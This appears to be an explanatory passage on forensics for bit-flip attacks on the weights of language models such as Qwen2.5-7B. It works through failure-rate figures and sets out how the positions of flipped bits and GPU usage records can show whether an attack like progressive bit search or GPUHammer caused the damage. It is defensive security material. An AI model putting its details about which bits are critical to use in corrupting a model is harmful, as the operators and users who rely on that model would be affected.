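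A checksum can show that the stored weights have changed, but not why. Cosmic radiation, a supply voltage set too low and memory cells that lose their charge can all flip bits without an attacker. These accidents are occasionally as destructive as an attack. Qwen2.5-7B had the highest failure rate in Liu and Chen's random trials, and they found that flipping one particular bit in that model raised its perplexity from 6 to 428,000.

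But such an accident is very unlikely on a healthy machine. Each trial flipped about 15.7 million of the model's 52 billion weight bits, far more than ordinary faults would. If every collapse came from a single critical bit, a 3.4% failure rate would mean the model has about 113 such bits, and a random flip would have about a 1 in 460 million chance of hitting one. If one isolated flip has ruined an 8-bit model of this kind, an attack is therefore a serious possibility.

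The positions of the flipped bits can provide further evidence, so the operator should save the damaged weights before reloading and compare them with the originals. A random flip in an 8-bit weight has a one in eight chance of hitting the top bit. The chance that random flips in ten weights would all hit the top bit is about one in a billion, but the progressive bit search regularly produces this pattern.

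This comparison is much less useful after an attack like GPUHammer, which needs only one flip in an arbitrary floating-point weight. A random flip in a 16-bit weight hits the top exponent bit one time in 16, so a single damaged weight could easily be an accident. The operator would have to rely on other evidence, such as a record of who else was using the GPU or a sudden rise in corrected memory errors, though a failing memory chip can also cause such a rise.
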